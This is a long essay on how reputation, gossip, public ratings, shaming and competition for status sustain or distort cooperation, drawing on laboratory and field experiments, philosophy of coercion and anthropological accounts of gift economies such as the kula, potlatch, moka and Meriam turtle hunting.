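The figure is about 91% when one in a hundred intended acts of help goes wrong. Under stern judging it is 50%, however rare mistakes are. A strict community may therefore be less able than a lenient one to tell good people from bad.

Communities can repair this. Sigmund describes a tolerant rule that overlooks a single refusal, and *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* presents a model in which people give each other graded scores instead of judging each other simply good or bad. People can also talk to each other, which they never do in the simulations. Hilbe and colleagues think that rules which fail when everyone judges alone may work very well when people share and discuss what they know.

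Some evidence suggests that the content of the discussion matters. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) had AI agents gossip in their own words about how others had behaved, then replaced the gossip with a 1 or a 0. Cooperation dropped sharply when the agents had no agreed meaning for the numbers. Even with an agreed meaning, several of the AI models cooperated less than they had with gossip. The paper's explanation is that open-ended gossip conveys why an act was good or bad, which a number leaves out. People may differ from AI agents here, but Ann's case suggests the same thing, since hearing that she refused damages her reputation unless people also hear that she refused a cheat.

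### Contributing and gossiping in the laboratory

A neighbour can refuse to help a shirker move house, but she can't stop him from benefiting from a public good such as clean water. *Reputation helps solve the 'tragedy of the commons'* (Milinski, Semmann and Krambeck, 2002) tested whether people would contribute to a public good in order to earn help elsewhere.

Researchers put 114 students into 19 groups of six. In a public-goods round, each student could put 2.50 German marks into a pot, which the researchers doubled and shared equally among all six. Each contributor therefore got back only 0.83 marks of their own 2.50. In a helping round, a student could give up 2.50 marks so that another would receive 4. Before deciding, the student saw on a screen what the other person had done in earlier rounds of both kinds.

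Contributions to the pot stayed high in the ten groups that alternated between the two kinds of round, but fell in the other nine, which began with eight public-goods rounds in a row. Students were more likely to refuse help to someone who had just contributed nothing to the pot. Refusing saved them 2.50 marks, so they could punish others without losing money.

After round 16, every group played four more public-goods rounds. The researchers told about half of the groups that there would be no more helping rounds, and contributions in those groups fell. Contributions held up in the other groups, where students might still need help later. Everyone in both sets of groups could see who was contributing, so visibility alone did not sustain contributions. Milinski told HealthDay that there has to be "another interaction among the same people in which reputation is of value".

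The students played under invented names, and nobody could win esteem that would last beyond the session. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people protect a reputation that will earn them money, but much weaker evidence that they protect one for esteem alone. If money no longer motivated people, something else would have to give them a reason to protect their reputations, as the marks did here.

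Milinski's students read each other's records on a screen, but people usually learn how someone has behaved from others. In *Gossip and Ostracism Promote Cooperation in Groups*, Feinberg, Willer and Schultz (2014) studied 216 people who made financial choices in groups. Participants readily told others which people had behaved selfishly. Those who heard this chose to deal with cooperative people and excluded selfish ones, which made it safer for everyone else to contribute. Groups cooperated more when they could gossip, and most when they could also exclude people. After being excluded, people cooperated about as much as those who had not been.

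This largely answers the worry that nobody would take the trouble to spread reputations. People seem to enjoy it. *Reputation structure in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment* cites a suggestion that two-thirds of conversation is about social topics. But the gossip might not be accurate. Members of a kibbutz (an Israeli commune) may gossip about one another for decades, and they have many more grudges to settle and friends to protect than people in a short experiment do.

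### Large groups and false reports

In a large population, q falls unless people have some way besides memory to keep track of each other. Suppose each person can remember how 200 others have behaved. In a village of 250, that would be about 80% of the people they might meet, more than the 60% needed in the sickbed example. In a town of 20,000 where people met at random, it would be 1%.

People mostly meet others they know or know of, which helps sustain cooperation. Sigmund adds that a person's circle probably grows over time, and that cooperation can stay stable in models that allow for this. But a newcomer has no record, so someone who refuses to help others can get the benefit of the doubt again by moving to another town.

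False reports do a different kind of damage. Suppose a fraction e of the reports people act on are wrong, and that errors are equally likely in both directions. Someone who helped then gets help next time with probability 1 − qe, and someone who refused gets it with probability 1 − q(1 − e). Helping therefore improves a person's chances by q(1 − 2e), and the condition becomes

q(1 − 2e) > c/b

With q at 0.9, helping is still worthwhile in the sickbed example if one report in ten is false, since the left side is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If one in five is false, the left side drops to 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 and helping is no longer worthwhile, even though people have a report on nearly everyone they meet. Organised lying could do more harm than these random errors, because liars can choose whom to protect and whom to ruin.

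People may also start to ignore what they hear about others' reputations. *A unified framework of direct and indirect reciprocity* (Schmid, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2021) describes two computational studies in which players could fake their own reputation or misrepresent someone else's. When information from others became unreliable, the players tended to ignore it and could then rely only on their own experience. In a big city, people have direct experience of almost none of the other residents.

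### What goes wrong with public ratings

Online marketplaces deal with the limits of memory by publishing everyone's rating. This raises q to nearly 1 and gives everyone the same information, which should also reduce the disagreements that ruined cooperation in Hilbe's simulations. Sigmund credits eBay's simple system with supporting a remarkably high level of honesty among strangers.

Ratings tend to rise over time and become less informative as they do. Filippas, Horton and Golden (2022), in *Reputation Inflation*, found that buyers' ratings of sellers became substantially more positive over time in five online marketplaces. Happier buyers could explain some of the increase, but in an earlier version, *Reputation in the Long-Run*, Filippas and Horton attributed at least 35% to 45% of the rise in one marketplace to raters lowering their standards.

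Filippas and colleagues argue that ratings rise because most raters don't want to hurt the person they are rating. If nearly everyone has five stars, a four-star rating does real harm, so a mildly disappointed buyer gives five. This pushes the average up, and the next four-star rating does even more harm. Raters on one marketplace were candid while their feedback was private, but scores began to rise when the marketplace suddenly made it public. Filippas and colleagues point out that ratings work because they can do harm, so raters' reluctance makes them less informative in the long run.

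Neighbours would probably be even more reluctant to give an unpaid carer a poor rating, especially if they expected to meet her at the shops. Once nearly everyone has a top rating, the main incentive left is to avoid the disgrace of a lower one.

Inflated ratings can still be useful. In *Learning from Online Ratings*, Hui, Klein and Stahl (2023) fitted a model to eBay data and found that after 25 transactions, ratings would correctly identify a seller's type more than 95% of the time. A busy seller may complete 25 transactions in a week, but a juror who serves once in ten years will never serve 25 times, so ratings could take far too long to identify bad jurors.

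People also manipulate ratings. Buyers and sellers on eBay used to rate each other, and a buyer who complained could expect a bad rating in return. In 2008 eBay stopped sellers from giving buyers negative ratings. Sellers can also pay for praise, or offer a refund to anyone who leaves five stars. In *Wealth Inequality Is Even Worse in Reputation Economies*, the science fiction writer Cory Doctorow (2016) describes a slower fraud, in which someone runs a small, honest eBay shop for years, then lists a batch of expensive goods, takes the money and disappears. Someone with little use for money would have less reason to do this, but people who wanted rank or influence would still have reason to fake a good record.

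### Whuffie and early luck

In Doctorow's 2003 novel *Down and Out in the Magic Kingdom*, necessities are free and machines have overcome death. People use a reputation score called whuffie to compete for what is still scarce, such as the right to run Disney World. According to *Your Reputation Online* (Themes, 2005), characters gain whuffie by baking a cake or writing a beautiful poem, and lose it by causing a traffic accident or publishing clumsy prose. The system reads opinions directly from people's minds, so bought reviews and polite exaggeration would be useless. It also calculates a different score for each viewer, based on the opinions of people that viewer respects.

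Doctorow later wrote that whuffie would make a terrible currency and produce worse inequality than money does. People with a high reputation get more chances to raise it further. They lead projects, give speeches, take credit when things go well, and blame others when they don't. In the novel, people who are good at flattering and frightening others accumulate whuffie.

Compounding of this kind can produce great inequality between people of equal merit. Suppose two equally good volunteers each start with one unit of credit. For each prominent task, the organisers choose one of them at random, with odds proportional to their credit, and the chosen volunteer gains another unit. Both have an equal chance of getting the first task, but whoever gets it has a two-in-three chance of getting the next. Mathematicians call this process Pólya's urn. In the long run, every possible split of the credit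 is equally likely, so in half of such pairs one volunteer ends up with more than three-quarters of it.

In field experiments published in 2014, Arnout van de Rijt and colleagues tested how much success leads to further success. They gave early success to randomly chosen people, for example by donating to new fundraising projects or giving awards to Wikipedia editors. In every setting, the recipients later did better than those who had received nothing, but a larger initial boost did not help much more than a small one. Early luck therefore matters, though probably less than in Pólya's urn. If each additional unit of credit helps less than the one before, the two volunteers' shares will drift back towards equality.

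Doctorow's claim that reputation would be more unequal than money rests on a novel and a few examples, such as entrepreneurs who ruin their investors and soon raise another fortune. One good reason to take it seriously is that a government can redistribute money through taxes, but nobody can transfer esteem. But Doctorow also says that reputation is a poor store of value, and parents can't leave it to their children as reliably as a house. In the novel, people with no whuffie still get the necessities.

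Holding unpopular opinions can also damage a person's reputation. In a remark reprinted in Gizmodo's *Cory Doctorow To Fans*, Doctorow called whuffie "powerfully normative and punishing of minority viewpoints". Unpopular opinions matter less when people pay with money, since a shopkeeper will usually sell bread to someone whose views he dislikes.

Reputation may also reward the wrong work. Doctorow contrasts a rich heir, who becomes a hero by giving away a couple of million without noticing the difference, with a poor person who takes in a foster child and gets almost no recognition. Organisers could limit the advantage of early luck by rotating the prominent tasks or by counting only recent conduct. Neither change would help the foster parent much, because hardly anyone sees that work.

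## Shame, exclusion and the line between pressure and coercion

Hardly anyone notices a foster parent's good work, but a whole street may notice a man who never takes a turn checking the water supply. His neighbours think less of him, and if he can tell, he may feel ashamed before anyone says anything. They may then criticise him openly, stop inviting him to things, or warn others about him. If they control something he needs, such as a job or a flat, they may withhold that too.

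He loses more with each step, and most steps also require more effort from his neighbours, since open criticism can start a quarrel and exclusion works only if most people join in.

### Disapproval with no penalty attached

Masclet, Noussair and colleagues (2003) studied disapproval on its own in *Monetary and Non-Monetary Punishment in the Voluntary Contributions Mechanism*. Students in the United States and France played a game in groups of four. In each round, everyone received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a shared pot. Each token in the pot paid 0.4 tokens to every member, so each player earned the most by keeping all their tokens. But if everyone had contributed everything, each would have ended the round with 32 tokens instead of 20.

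After ten rounds, the researchers let players respond to each other's contributions. In some groups, a player could send each of the others up to ten points to express disapproval. These points were free to send and did not reduce the recipient's earnings. In other groups, each point removed a tenth of the recipient's earnings for that round, and the sender had to pay for it.

Average contributions rose from 6.55 to 8.97 tokens where players could only disapprove, and from 6.03 to 11.14 where they could impose fines. Disapproval did as well as fines for the first five rounds and then fell behind. But fines cost money for both the player who imposed them and the player fined, so by the later rounds players in the two kinds of group earned similar amounts. When disapproval and fines ended after round 20, contributions fell in all 23 groups.

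Disapproval had much less effect when players didn't stay in the same group. In sessions where the researchers reshuffled the groups every round, contributions averaged only 4.97 tokens when players could send disapproval points.

Disapproval also seemed to work only when more than one player expressed it. Players who received more than 15 of a possible 30 points tended to give more in the next round, and those who received fewer tended to give less. Each critic could send only ten points, so it took at least two critics to have this effect. When points were fines, a single point was enough. Masclet and colleagues suggest that people respond to disapproval when they see that the others broadly share it. This limits the power of a single critic, but it doesn't protect anyone who faces a united majority.

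### Telling the neighbours

A much larger experiment tested disapproval outside the laboratory. Gerber, Green and Larimer (2008), in *Social Pressure and Voter Turnout*, sent letters to about 80,000 households in Michigan 11 days before the August 2006 primary election, and sent nothing to another 99,999. Every letter urged people to do their civic duty and vote, but the letters differed in who would find out whether the recipients voted.

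| Letter | What it added to the appeal to civic duty | Turnout |
|---|---|---|
| No letter | | 29.7% |
| Civic duty | Nothing | 31.5% |
| Being studied | Researchers would check the public records but tell nobody | 32.2% |
| Household | A list of who at that address had voted before, with an update to follow | 34.5% |
| Neighbours | The same list for the household and people living nearby | 37.8% |

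The last letter raised turnout by 8.1 percentage points, about as much as a visit from a canvasser. Each extra vote cost the senders $1.93, compared with roughly $20 for canvassing. The letters had much the same effect on regular and occasional voters, so Gerber and colleagues found no sign that pressure undermined people's own sense of duty.

The price of $1.93 is low because it leaves out the letters' effect on recipients, who bear most of the burden. Many who received the last letter phoned to demand that the senders take them off the mailing list. Gerber and colleagues say they don't advocate shaming, but they expect political campaigns to adopt it because it is cheap.

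Everyone in the study had voted in the 2004 presidential election, so they were already fairly willing to vote. Even so, more than six in ten of those who got the strongest letter did not vote. J-PAL suggests that the pressure's effect may have faded by a later presidential election, or that excitement about the contest may have hidden it.

Voting takes an hour or so, but tax debts come in every size, so they can be used to test whether shame gets people to make larger sacrifices. By January 2015, 23 American states were publishing the names of people who owed them tax. For *Shaming Tax Delinquents*, Perez-Truglia and Troiano (2015) sent letters to 34,334 people on the lists in Kansas, Kentucky and Wisconsin. The researchers told some recipients that they were also informing the neighbours about the list, and told others that nobody else in their area was getting a letter about it.

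Involving the neighbours raised the share of people who paid within ten weeks by 2.1 percentage points, about a fifth of the average payment rate, among the quarter with the smallest debts (up to $2,273). It had no detectable effect on people with larger debts. A reminder of the interest and penalties raised the share who paid by 0.7 points, whatever the size of the debt.

Perez-Truglia and Troiano conclude that there is a limit to what people will pay to protect their reputation. This is plausible, but someone who owes $50,000 may not have the money. The smallest debts must also have come almost entirely from Kentucky, because the other two states listed only people who owed more than $2,500 or $5,000. With those reservations, the result suggests that shame might get someone to check a water system for an evening but would be much less likely to get them to look after a sick stranger for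 a year.

Praise can also backfire. Manwaring and Tanner (2024) point out that publicly thanking property taxpayers reveals who owns property. Where relatives expect richer family members to share their money, this makes being a good citizen more expensive.

### What shame does to the people who feel it

These experiments measured what people did, but not how much being on a public list hurt. *Measuring the Welfare Effects of Shame and Pride* (Butera, Metcalfe and colleagues, 2019) measured that hurt in money. The researchers recruited 428 members of a North Carolina gym chain run by the YMCA, a charity, for a month-long programme in which a donor gave the charity $2 for each day a member attended. About half the members, chosen at random, would also have their attendance revealed to everyone else in the programme.

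Before the month began, each member said whether they would want this publicity if they made no visits, one visit, two visits and so on, and how much of an $8 reward they would give up to get their choice. The researchers acted on the answers of one member in ten, so everyone had a reason to answer honestly.

Publicity raised attendance by about 17%, or 1.2 visits. On average, members would pay about $2 to keep very low attendance secret and about $2 to have very high attendance publicized. As Bénabou and Tirole noted, gains in image brought diminishing returns, so shame had a stronger effect than pride. Butera and colleagues estimate that extending the scheme to all the gyms' members would produce 1.75 extra visits per person and leave each person $3.41 worse off on average, or about $2 per extra visit. The $3.41 loss counts only shame and pride, not any benefit from the exercise.

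A financial reward could have produced the same change without that loss, but that option might not exist in a world where pay no longer motivates people.

The same researchers had three other groups raise money for the Red Cross by tapping keys on a computer. When the researchers published participants' results with photographs, all three groups worked 13% to 14% harder. Strangers recruited online gained more from pride than they lost from shame. For students in a university's pool of volunteers, the gains and losses were roughly equal, and for classmates on a business course, the losses were larger. The lowest quarter of performers in every group were worse off overall. The groups differed in many ways, but the pattern suggests that people feel more shame when they know each other.

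Butera and colleagues (2022) still report large gains for high performers and large losses for low performers in the published version. Fries (2023), in *Replication Report*, reproduced the results of the key-tapping experiment and found two minor errors.

### When groups punish their most generous members

Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, found that groups may punish the people who do most as well as those who do least. They had 1,120 students in 16 cities play nearly the same game that Masclet and colleagues used. A player could spend one token to take three from another player.

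In every city, some students punished others who had given at least as much as they had. In Boston this was rare, and average contributions were 18.0 tokens out of 20 with punishment and 9.3 without it. In Athens it was common, and students gave an average of 5.7 tokens with punishment and 6.4 without it. Across the 16 cities, average contributions were lower where this kind of punishment was more common, with a correlation of −0.90. In five cities the chance to punish made no significant difference to contributions.

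Revenge probably explains much of this, since players who had just lost tokens were more likely to take tokens from generous players in the next round. Some may also have resented people who made them look mean. Such punishment was more common in countries where people were more tolerant of tax evasion and fare dodging, and where they had less confidence in the police and courts. Students in one city can't represent a whole country, but informal pressure seems to work better alongside strong institutions than as a replacement for weak ones.

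In the earlier experiment, when players could fine each other, those who gave little tended to punish those who gave a lot, and fines made generous players give less afterwards. Masclet and colleagues found neither pattern when players could only express disapproval. Communities might therefore avoid some spite by keeping disapproval separate from penalties that take something away.

### Shaming that lets people back in

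The effect of shame also depends on what happens afterwards. In *Crime, Shame and Reintegration* (1989), the Australian criminologist John Braithwaite distinguished two ways of shaming an offender. Reintegrative shaming condemns the act while treating the person with respect, and it ends in forgiveness. Stigmatising shaming treats the person as bad and never ends, so "thief" becomes the main thing anyone knows about them. Edelman and Harris write in *Reintegrative shaming* that the theory predicts less crime in societies that practise reintegrative shaming than in those that stigmatise offenders.

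People who have no way back into a group have little to gain from behaving well, and may look for esteem among other outcasts. If making amends would let them return, they have a reason to do it.

Braithwaite cites a review by Colin Leach and Atilla Cidam that combined 90 samples totalling 12,364 people. Shame was linked to more constructive behaviour, such as helping others or trying to improve, when people could repair what they had done (g = 0.47), and to less constructive behaviour when they couldn't (g = −0.34). Both effects are moderate, with g measuring the strength of the link in standard deviations. Braithwaite also reports research by Eliza Ahmed in which forgiveness reduced bullying even more than reintegrative shaming did.

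The evidence about offenders is more mixed. *Shaming, Shame and Recidivism* (Harris, 2007) surveyed 652 tax offenders, and its results were consistent with the theory. The Reintegrative Shaming Experiments in the Australian Capital Territory compared ordinary court cases with conferences, where offenders discuss the harm with the people affected. *Taking stock of the Reintegrative Shaming Experiments (RISE)* describes this as one of the most comprehensive studies of such conferences. Interviews with 720 drink-drivers showed that conferences did more than courts to welcome offenders back, but the drivers didn't find them any less stigmatising. Contrary to the theory, a separate analysis of 249 cases involving young offenders found that feeling stigmatised did not significantly predict whether they expected to offend again.

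The theory's best-supported claim is therefore that shame is more useful when people can repair the damage. Someone who misses a turn caring for a sick person can make up for it by taking the next one, but this does much less to restore their reputation if a public record shows the missed turn for ten years.

### When does social pressure become coercion?

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill warned that public opinion could be a worse tyrant than many governments because it leaves people "fewer means of escape" and reaches into the details of their lives. He still wanted people to be open about what they thought of each other. They could avoid someone whose habits they disliked, and even warn their friends. But he objected to making someone suffer as a punishment for faults that harmed nobody else.

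Mill also saw that opinion has most power over people who need others' goodwill to earn a living. They might "as well be imprisoned, as excluded from the means of earning their bread". People with independent money were protected from this pressure. A guaranteed income could give everyone the same protection, provided it didn't depend on good conduct. A society without effective wages might then leave people freer to ignore their neighbours than they are now.

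The philosopher Robert Nozick offered a more exact test in the essay *Coercion* (1969). A threat makes someone worse off than a baseline if they refuse, while an offer makes them better off than that baseline if they accept. The baseline can be hard to choose. Suppose Ruth drives her neighbour Tom to hospital every week as a favour, then says she will stop unless he joins the care rota. This is a threat if the baseline is what Tom can expect to happen, because he will lose his lift if he refuses, but it is an offer if the baseline is what Ruth owes him, because she never had to drive him.

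Nozick suggested that when the two baselines differ, the right one may be whichever the recipient of the proposal would prefer. In his example, a slave owner beats a slave every day and promises to skip a day if the slave does some task. The slave would prefer the baseline in which nobody beats him, so the promise is a threat. Tom would prefer to keep his weekly lift, so Ruth is threatening him too, though far less seriously. This doesn't settle whether she is wrong to do so.

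This test fits exclusion better than it fits opinion. Brennan and Pettit point out that nobody can decide what to think of someone, so Ruth can warn Tom that she will think less of him, but she can't threaten to. She can choose whether to stop driving him, stop speaking to him or put his name on a list, so she can threaten to do any of those.

Some people hold that disapproval never coerces anyone, even when it leads to exclusion. They argue that nobody has a right to other people's admiration or company, and that a rule forcing Ruth to keep inviting Tom to dinner would protect his freedom by taking away hers. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued similarly in *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960) that someone who invites only well-mannered guests coerces nobody, because people can do without the party.

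Hayek himself made an exception for the owner of the only spring in an oasis, who can coerce everyone who has to drink from it just by refusing to sell them water. A village can control companionship in the same way. If Tom can't move away and everyone he knows stops speaking to him, each of them is exercising an ordinary freedom, but together they leave him with nobody to talk to. He may join the rota for the same reason he would obey the owner of the spring. Some would call this oppression rather than coercion because nobody planned it, but that doesn't make Tom any freer to refuse.

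Paul Billingham and Tom Parr argue in *Online Public Shaming* (2020) that public shaming can support valuable norms, but only if it is proportionate and the people doing it are accountable. They think most online shaming fails these conditions. Linda Radzik argues in *The Ethics of Social Punishment* (2020) that people punish each other in ordinary life with rebukes and cold shoulders, and that this can be legitimate but needs to be justified, like other punishments.

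In *Against Online Public Shaming* (2021), Guy Aitchison and Saladin Meckled-Garcia describe online shaming as a collective punishment that attacks a person's character and is meant to exclude them from normal relations with others. They think it is presumptively wrong because it denies people basic respect and a fair process.

A problem with defending public shaming is that nobody controls how much of it one person receives. A thousand people may each send a mild rebuke that is proportionate on its own, but together the rebukes can crush the person who receives them. A neighbour's quiet word about a missed turn at a shared chore doesn't build up like this, and it leaves room for an apology.

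### Five questions about any system of esteem

Whether people can really refuse to contribute depends on the same five things in a village, a monastery or a national scoring system.

**Does a bad verdict deprive anyone of their livelihood, housing or freedom of movement?** Suppose two towns post the names of people who skip litter duty. In one, Leila gets teased at the bakery. In the other, the housing office checks the list before renewing her lease, so she picks up litter to keep her home. Italy once came close to the second arrangement. According to Gerber and colleagues, officials posted non-voters' names outside the town hall and stamped "Did not vote" on their certificates of good conduct, which could make it harder to find a job or daycare.

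**Can people leave?** Marek can quit a choir that scolds him for missing rehearsals and lose only the singing. His cousin lives on a small island where everyone shares the lifeboat duty. To escape her neighbours' disapproval, she would have to give up her house, her friends and her children's school, so a formal right to leave is worth little to her.

**Can people go unobserved?** Joan stops reading to hospital patients for a month because she is depressed and doesn't want to tell anyone. If a screen in the lobby shows every volunteer's hours, she has to keep going, explain herself or let people think she is lazy. Privacy protects her, but it also weakens the incentive, as it did when Californian residents signed up for the blackout scheme by code instead of by name. Some societies have accepted a weaker incentive in exchange for privacy. Gerber and colleagues suggest that the secret ballot,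 and rules keeping party officials away from the polls, helped to lower American turnout after the 1880s because others could no longer watch voters so closely.

**Can people contest the verdict?** Suppose a sensor fails and an app wrongly records that Pavel missed his shift. If a named person can check the evidence and correct the record, the mistake may take Pavel an afternoon to fix. If the app has already sent the record to the whole town and nobody is in charge of the app, he may never clear his name. Gossip has no formal appeal either, but Pavel can at least talk to the people spreading it. Someone other than the accusers also needs to decide the appeal, or a group that resents its most generous members could find them guilty and then reject their appeals.

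**Are there other sources of esteem?** Ines and Dov are both bad at committee work, and the committee lets them know it. Ines also has a chess club, where people admire her. Dov has no other circle, so the committee's opinion of him is the only one he has. A single score visible everywhere would put Ines in Dov's position, because the chess players would see what the committee thought of her.

A group's harshness matters less if people can leave, and even a community that is hard to leave, such as one on an island, can do only limited harm if its members do no more than grumble. Pressure is most clearly coercive when an unfavorable judgment deprives a person of something they need and they can neither leave nor appeal. In other cases, coercion is a matter of degree, and people may reasonably disagree about where to draw the line.

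### The less necessary the task, the less pressure it justifies

Pressure hurts some people, so the task has to be worth enough to make up for it. In the earlier example of ten neighbours and their water supply, an evening's checking was worth 10 units to the group and was a burden of 6 to whoever did it. Getting someone to do it leaves the group better off only if

hurt caused by the pressure < benefit of the task − burden of doing it

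The limit here is 10 − 6 = 4 units of hurt, including the hurt felt by people who still refuse. If a machine finds most of the faults, so that a human check adds only 7 units, the limit falls to 1. If the check adds only 5, even the gentlest pressure makes the neighbours worse off overall, because the burden on the person doing the work exceeds the benefit to everyone.

As machines take over necessary work, the amount of pressure people can justify putting on each other should therefore fall. Those who think shaming violates a person's dignity will set the limit lower still, because they don't think a benefit to the group, however large, is enough to justify it.

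However, a community could go on shaming people over tasks that no longer matter. People judge each other by comparison, so neighbours who all sweep the pavement may look down on the one household that doesn't, even if a machine would sweep it just as well.

Some tasks would still matter a great deal. If a missed fault in the AI system could poison the whole town, checking for faults would have an enormous benefit, and the formula would permit almost any amount of pressure on people to do it. Although Mill feared the power of public opinion, he thought that society could compel people to give evidence in court and do their share of the common defence.

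A task can be vital even if no particular person is vital to it. If 500 people can check a system and only ten are needed, someone who refuses can be replaced by asking the next person. When too few people volunteer, an open legal duty such as jury service may be better than shame. It is coercive, but it can have a fixed penalty, a list of accepted excuses and a right of appeal, and it ends on a known date. Voters can also debate whether a task is important enough to justify such a law, which matters because anyone who wants a task done has a reason to call it vital.

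This reply is weakest when only a few people have the necessary skill. If six engineers in a region understand its water system well enough to oversee the AI that runs it, each refusal is a serious loss, and a legal duty would fall on the same six people. The argument from proportion gives them little protection until others learn the job.

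## Competing for rank in gift economies and leisured classes

Suppose one of the six engineers who understand a region's water system will become its chief engineer. All six may work harder than anyone asked them to, and nobody has to shame them into it. But only one can have the title, and the other five can't recover the free time they gave up competing for it.

Economists call this kind of competition a contest. Several people spend effort, time or money to win a prize, and neither the winner nor the losers get back what they spent. *An Introduction to Contests*, a textbook chapter, gives examples including wars, lawsuits and a chef's pursuit of a Michelin star.

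### How much a contest uses up

In the standard model, which comes from the economist Gordon Tullock, a person's chance of winning equals their share of everyone's effort. If one person's effort is x, the total is X and the prize is worth V, then

expected gain = V × (x ÷ X) − x

One more unit of effort raises that person's chance by (X − x) ÷ X². The extra unit is worthwhile as long as V times this increase is more than 1. When n equal rivals have all reached that limit, each spends V(n − 1) ÷ n². Corchón, in *The theory of contests*, gives the total as

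total effort = V(n − 1) ÷ n

When ten rivals compete for a prize worth 100, each puts in effort worth 9, for a total of 90. Each has a one-in-ten chance of winning, which is worth 10, so each gains 1 on average. Someone who halved their effort while the others kept theirs the same would gain 0.76 on average, and someone who doubled it would gain only 0.18, so nobody wants to change. If all ten halved their effort together, their chances would stay the same and each would save 4.5, while drawing lots would save the group all 90.

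Whether the 90 is wasted depends on what the rivals do to win. If they flatter the committee, all of it is wasted, but if they look for faults in the water system, the town benefits from the work of all ten, including the nine who lose. When the prize is rank, the winner moves up only because others move down, so the group gains overall only if the work is worth more than 90 to everyone else. Corchón similarly says that a planner concerned with general welfare would stop many fights over monopoly rights but might subsidise a research contest.

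Contests also attract more people when the alternatives get worse. In Corchón's model, people choose between a contest and ordinary productive work, and they enter the contest until both leave them equally well off. If ordinary work gives each person a net gain of 4, five people compete for a prize of 100 and spend 80 between them. If the gain is 1, ten people compete and spend 90, and if it is 0.25, twenty compete and spend 95. More people should therefore compete for honours in a society where wages hardly matter.

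People with little chance of winning may not compete at all. If two rivals find the work equally hard and a third finds every unit of it twice as hard, Corchón's equations imply that the third does best to stay out. A prize for the best carer might therefore draw extra work only from the two most gifted carers in town.

Organisers can reduce the effort rivals put into a contest by letting chance play a larger part in the result. In Corchón's full formula, total effort is proportional to how strongly effort affects the outcome, so halving that influence would cut the total from 90 to 45. This is an improvement if the rivals were flattering a committee, but not if they were doing useful work such as checking the water.

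People in laboratory contests often spend too much, and their combined spending can exceed the value of the prize, which the standard theory can't explain. The economist Sheremeta suggests that they enjoy winning and want to finish ahead of others, and that some misjudge their chances.

### Why abundance doesn't end the race

Positional goods would stay scarce even if machines made everything else cheap. The economist Fred Hirsch argued in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976) that growth intensifies competition for them. As ordinary goods get cheaper, people have more money to spend on getting a quieter beach than their neighbours or a better degree than other applicants. Hirsch compared the result to a crowd in which everyone stands on tiptoe and no one sees better.

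Robert Frank, another economist, often uses the example of parents who bid up the price of houses near good schools, even though half of all school places remain in the worse half of schools. His remedy is a steeply progressive tax on spending, which would restrain everyone at the same time. Nobody can tax esteem, but organisers could restrain competition for it in a similar way by capping the hours that count towards an honour.

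Praise may set off more rivalry than other rewards. Sara Solnick and David Hemenway (1998) asked people at the Harvard School of Public Health whether they would rather have more of something or more of it than other people. About half said they would accept half the income if it put them ahead of everyone else. Being ahead mattered most for good looks and a supervisor's praise, and least for holidays. The choices were hypothetical, and people at Harvard may be unusually competitive. Still, a community might see less rivalry if it thanked its carers with time off instead of public praise.

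### Competing to give things away

In some societies people win rank by giving. The French sociologist Marcel Mauss compared several of them in *The Gift* (1925) and found that people were obliged to give, to accept what others gave them, and to give something back later. The gifts looked voluntary, but refusing to give or to accept came close to declaring war. Anyone who could not give something back lost face, so a large gift could humble the person who received it.

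In the kula ring, which Bronisław Malinowski described in *Argonauts of the Western Pacific* (1922), men from islands off eastern New Guinea sailed long distances to exchange shell ornaments. Red necklaces travelled clockwise around the ring and white armbands counterclockwise. Nobody kept a piece permanently. A man gained renown from the famous pieces he had held, so one armband could raise the reputations of many men in turn. The voyagers also bartered for everyday goods, but haggling over kula valuables was disgraceful.

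Along the Pacific coast of Canada and Alaska, a family that wanted to claim a title or mourn a chief held a potlatch. The family gave its guests a feast and property, and guests who accepted the gifts became witnesses to the claim. Among the Kwakwaka'wakw of British Columbia, some chiefs tried to outdo their rivals by giving away thousands of blankets, which the guests could use. Others destroyed property by burning fish oil or breaking valuable copper plates.

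The most extravagant potlatches are poor evidence of what gift-giving does by itself. In *Fighting with Property* (1950), the anthropologist Helen Codere traced their growth in the nineteenth century, when trade and wages were bringing in new wealth. Disease had killed so many people that there were more titles than heirs, and the wars in which men had won renown were over. Canada banned the potlatch in 1885 and didn't lift the ban until 1951.

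Andrew Strathern's *The Rope of Moka* (1971) describes the moka, a system of gift exchange among the Melpa people in the highlands of Papua New Guinea. A man who received pigs and shells had to return more than he got, and he earned his prestige from the excess. If each return were 50% larger than the gift before it, 8 pigs would call for 12, then 18, then 27. The Melpa called the leaders of these exchanges big-men and looked down on those with nothing to give as "rubbish men".

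Moka did some good, since groups that had fought each other could use it to make peace. But women raised most of the pigs, while men made the speeches and gained the prestige. In the contest formula, each rival bears the full burden of his own effort, so a big-man whose wives did much of the work had reason to compete harder than the formula predicts.

### Why Meriam men hunt turtles

Anthropologists have closely measured one of these contests among the Meriam, who live on Mer, a small island between Australia and New Guinea. The Meriam numbered about 430 when they were studied in the 1990s. A few years after a death, the family unveils an elaborate tombstone and holds a feast open to everyone. *Turtle hunting and tombstone opening* (Smith and Bliege Bird, 2000) examines why some men go to great trouble to supply turtles for these feasts.

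From about May to October, the only turtles within reach are on reefs 16 to 20 kilometres away. A hunt leader takes a crew of three to six out by motorboat. When they catch up with a turtle of 100 kilograms or more, a younger man jumps into the water to secure it. The crew delivers the turtle alive to the family. The hunters get only an ordinary serving of meat at the feast, and they pay for the fuel themselves, about 60 Australian dollars a boat.

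Smith and Bliege Bird explain this as costly signalling. People believe a signal when it would be too hard for someone without the right qualities to send it. A turtle in that season is good evidence that the hunt leader knows the reefs, can lead a crew and has the means to be generous. Gossip at the feast spreads the news of who supplied it. When 18 men named the best hunters, three men received 38% of the nominations. Supplying a small male turtle, which has less fat, can bring ridicule instead.

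The theory also explains why hunters would display their skill by giving away food. Free food draws a crowd, while few people would see a man prove his strength by fighting a neighbour. *The benefits of costly signaling* (Smith, Bliege Bird and Bird, 2003) reports that an average of 175 people ate at each feast supplied by hunters. Gintis, Smith and Bowles (2001) showed in a mathematical model that such giving can last even if the giver never deals with the recipients again, because observers learn something about the giver that helps them decide how to treat him. But other people also use the crowd for displays that provide no food, such as top-spinning and brawls.

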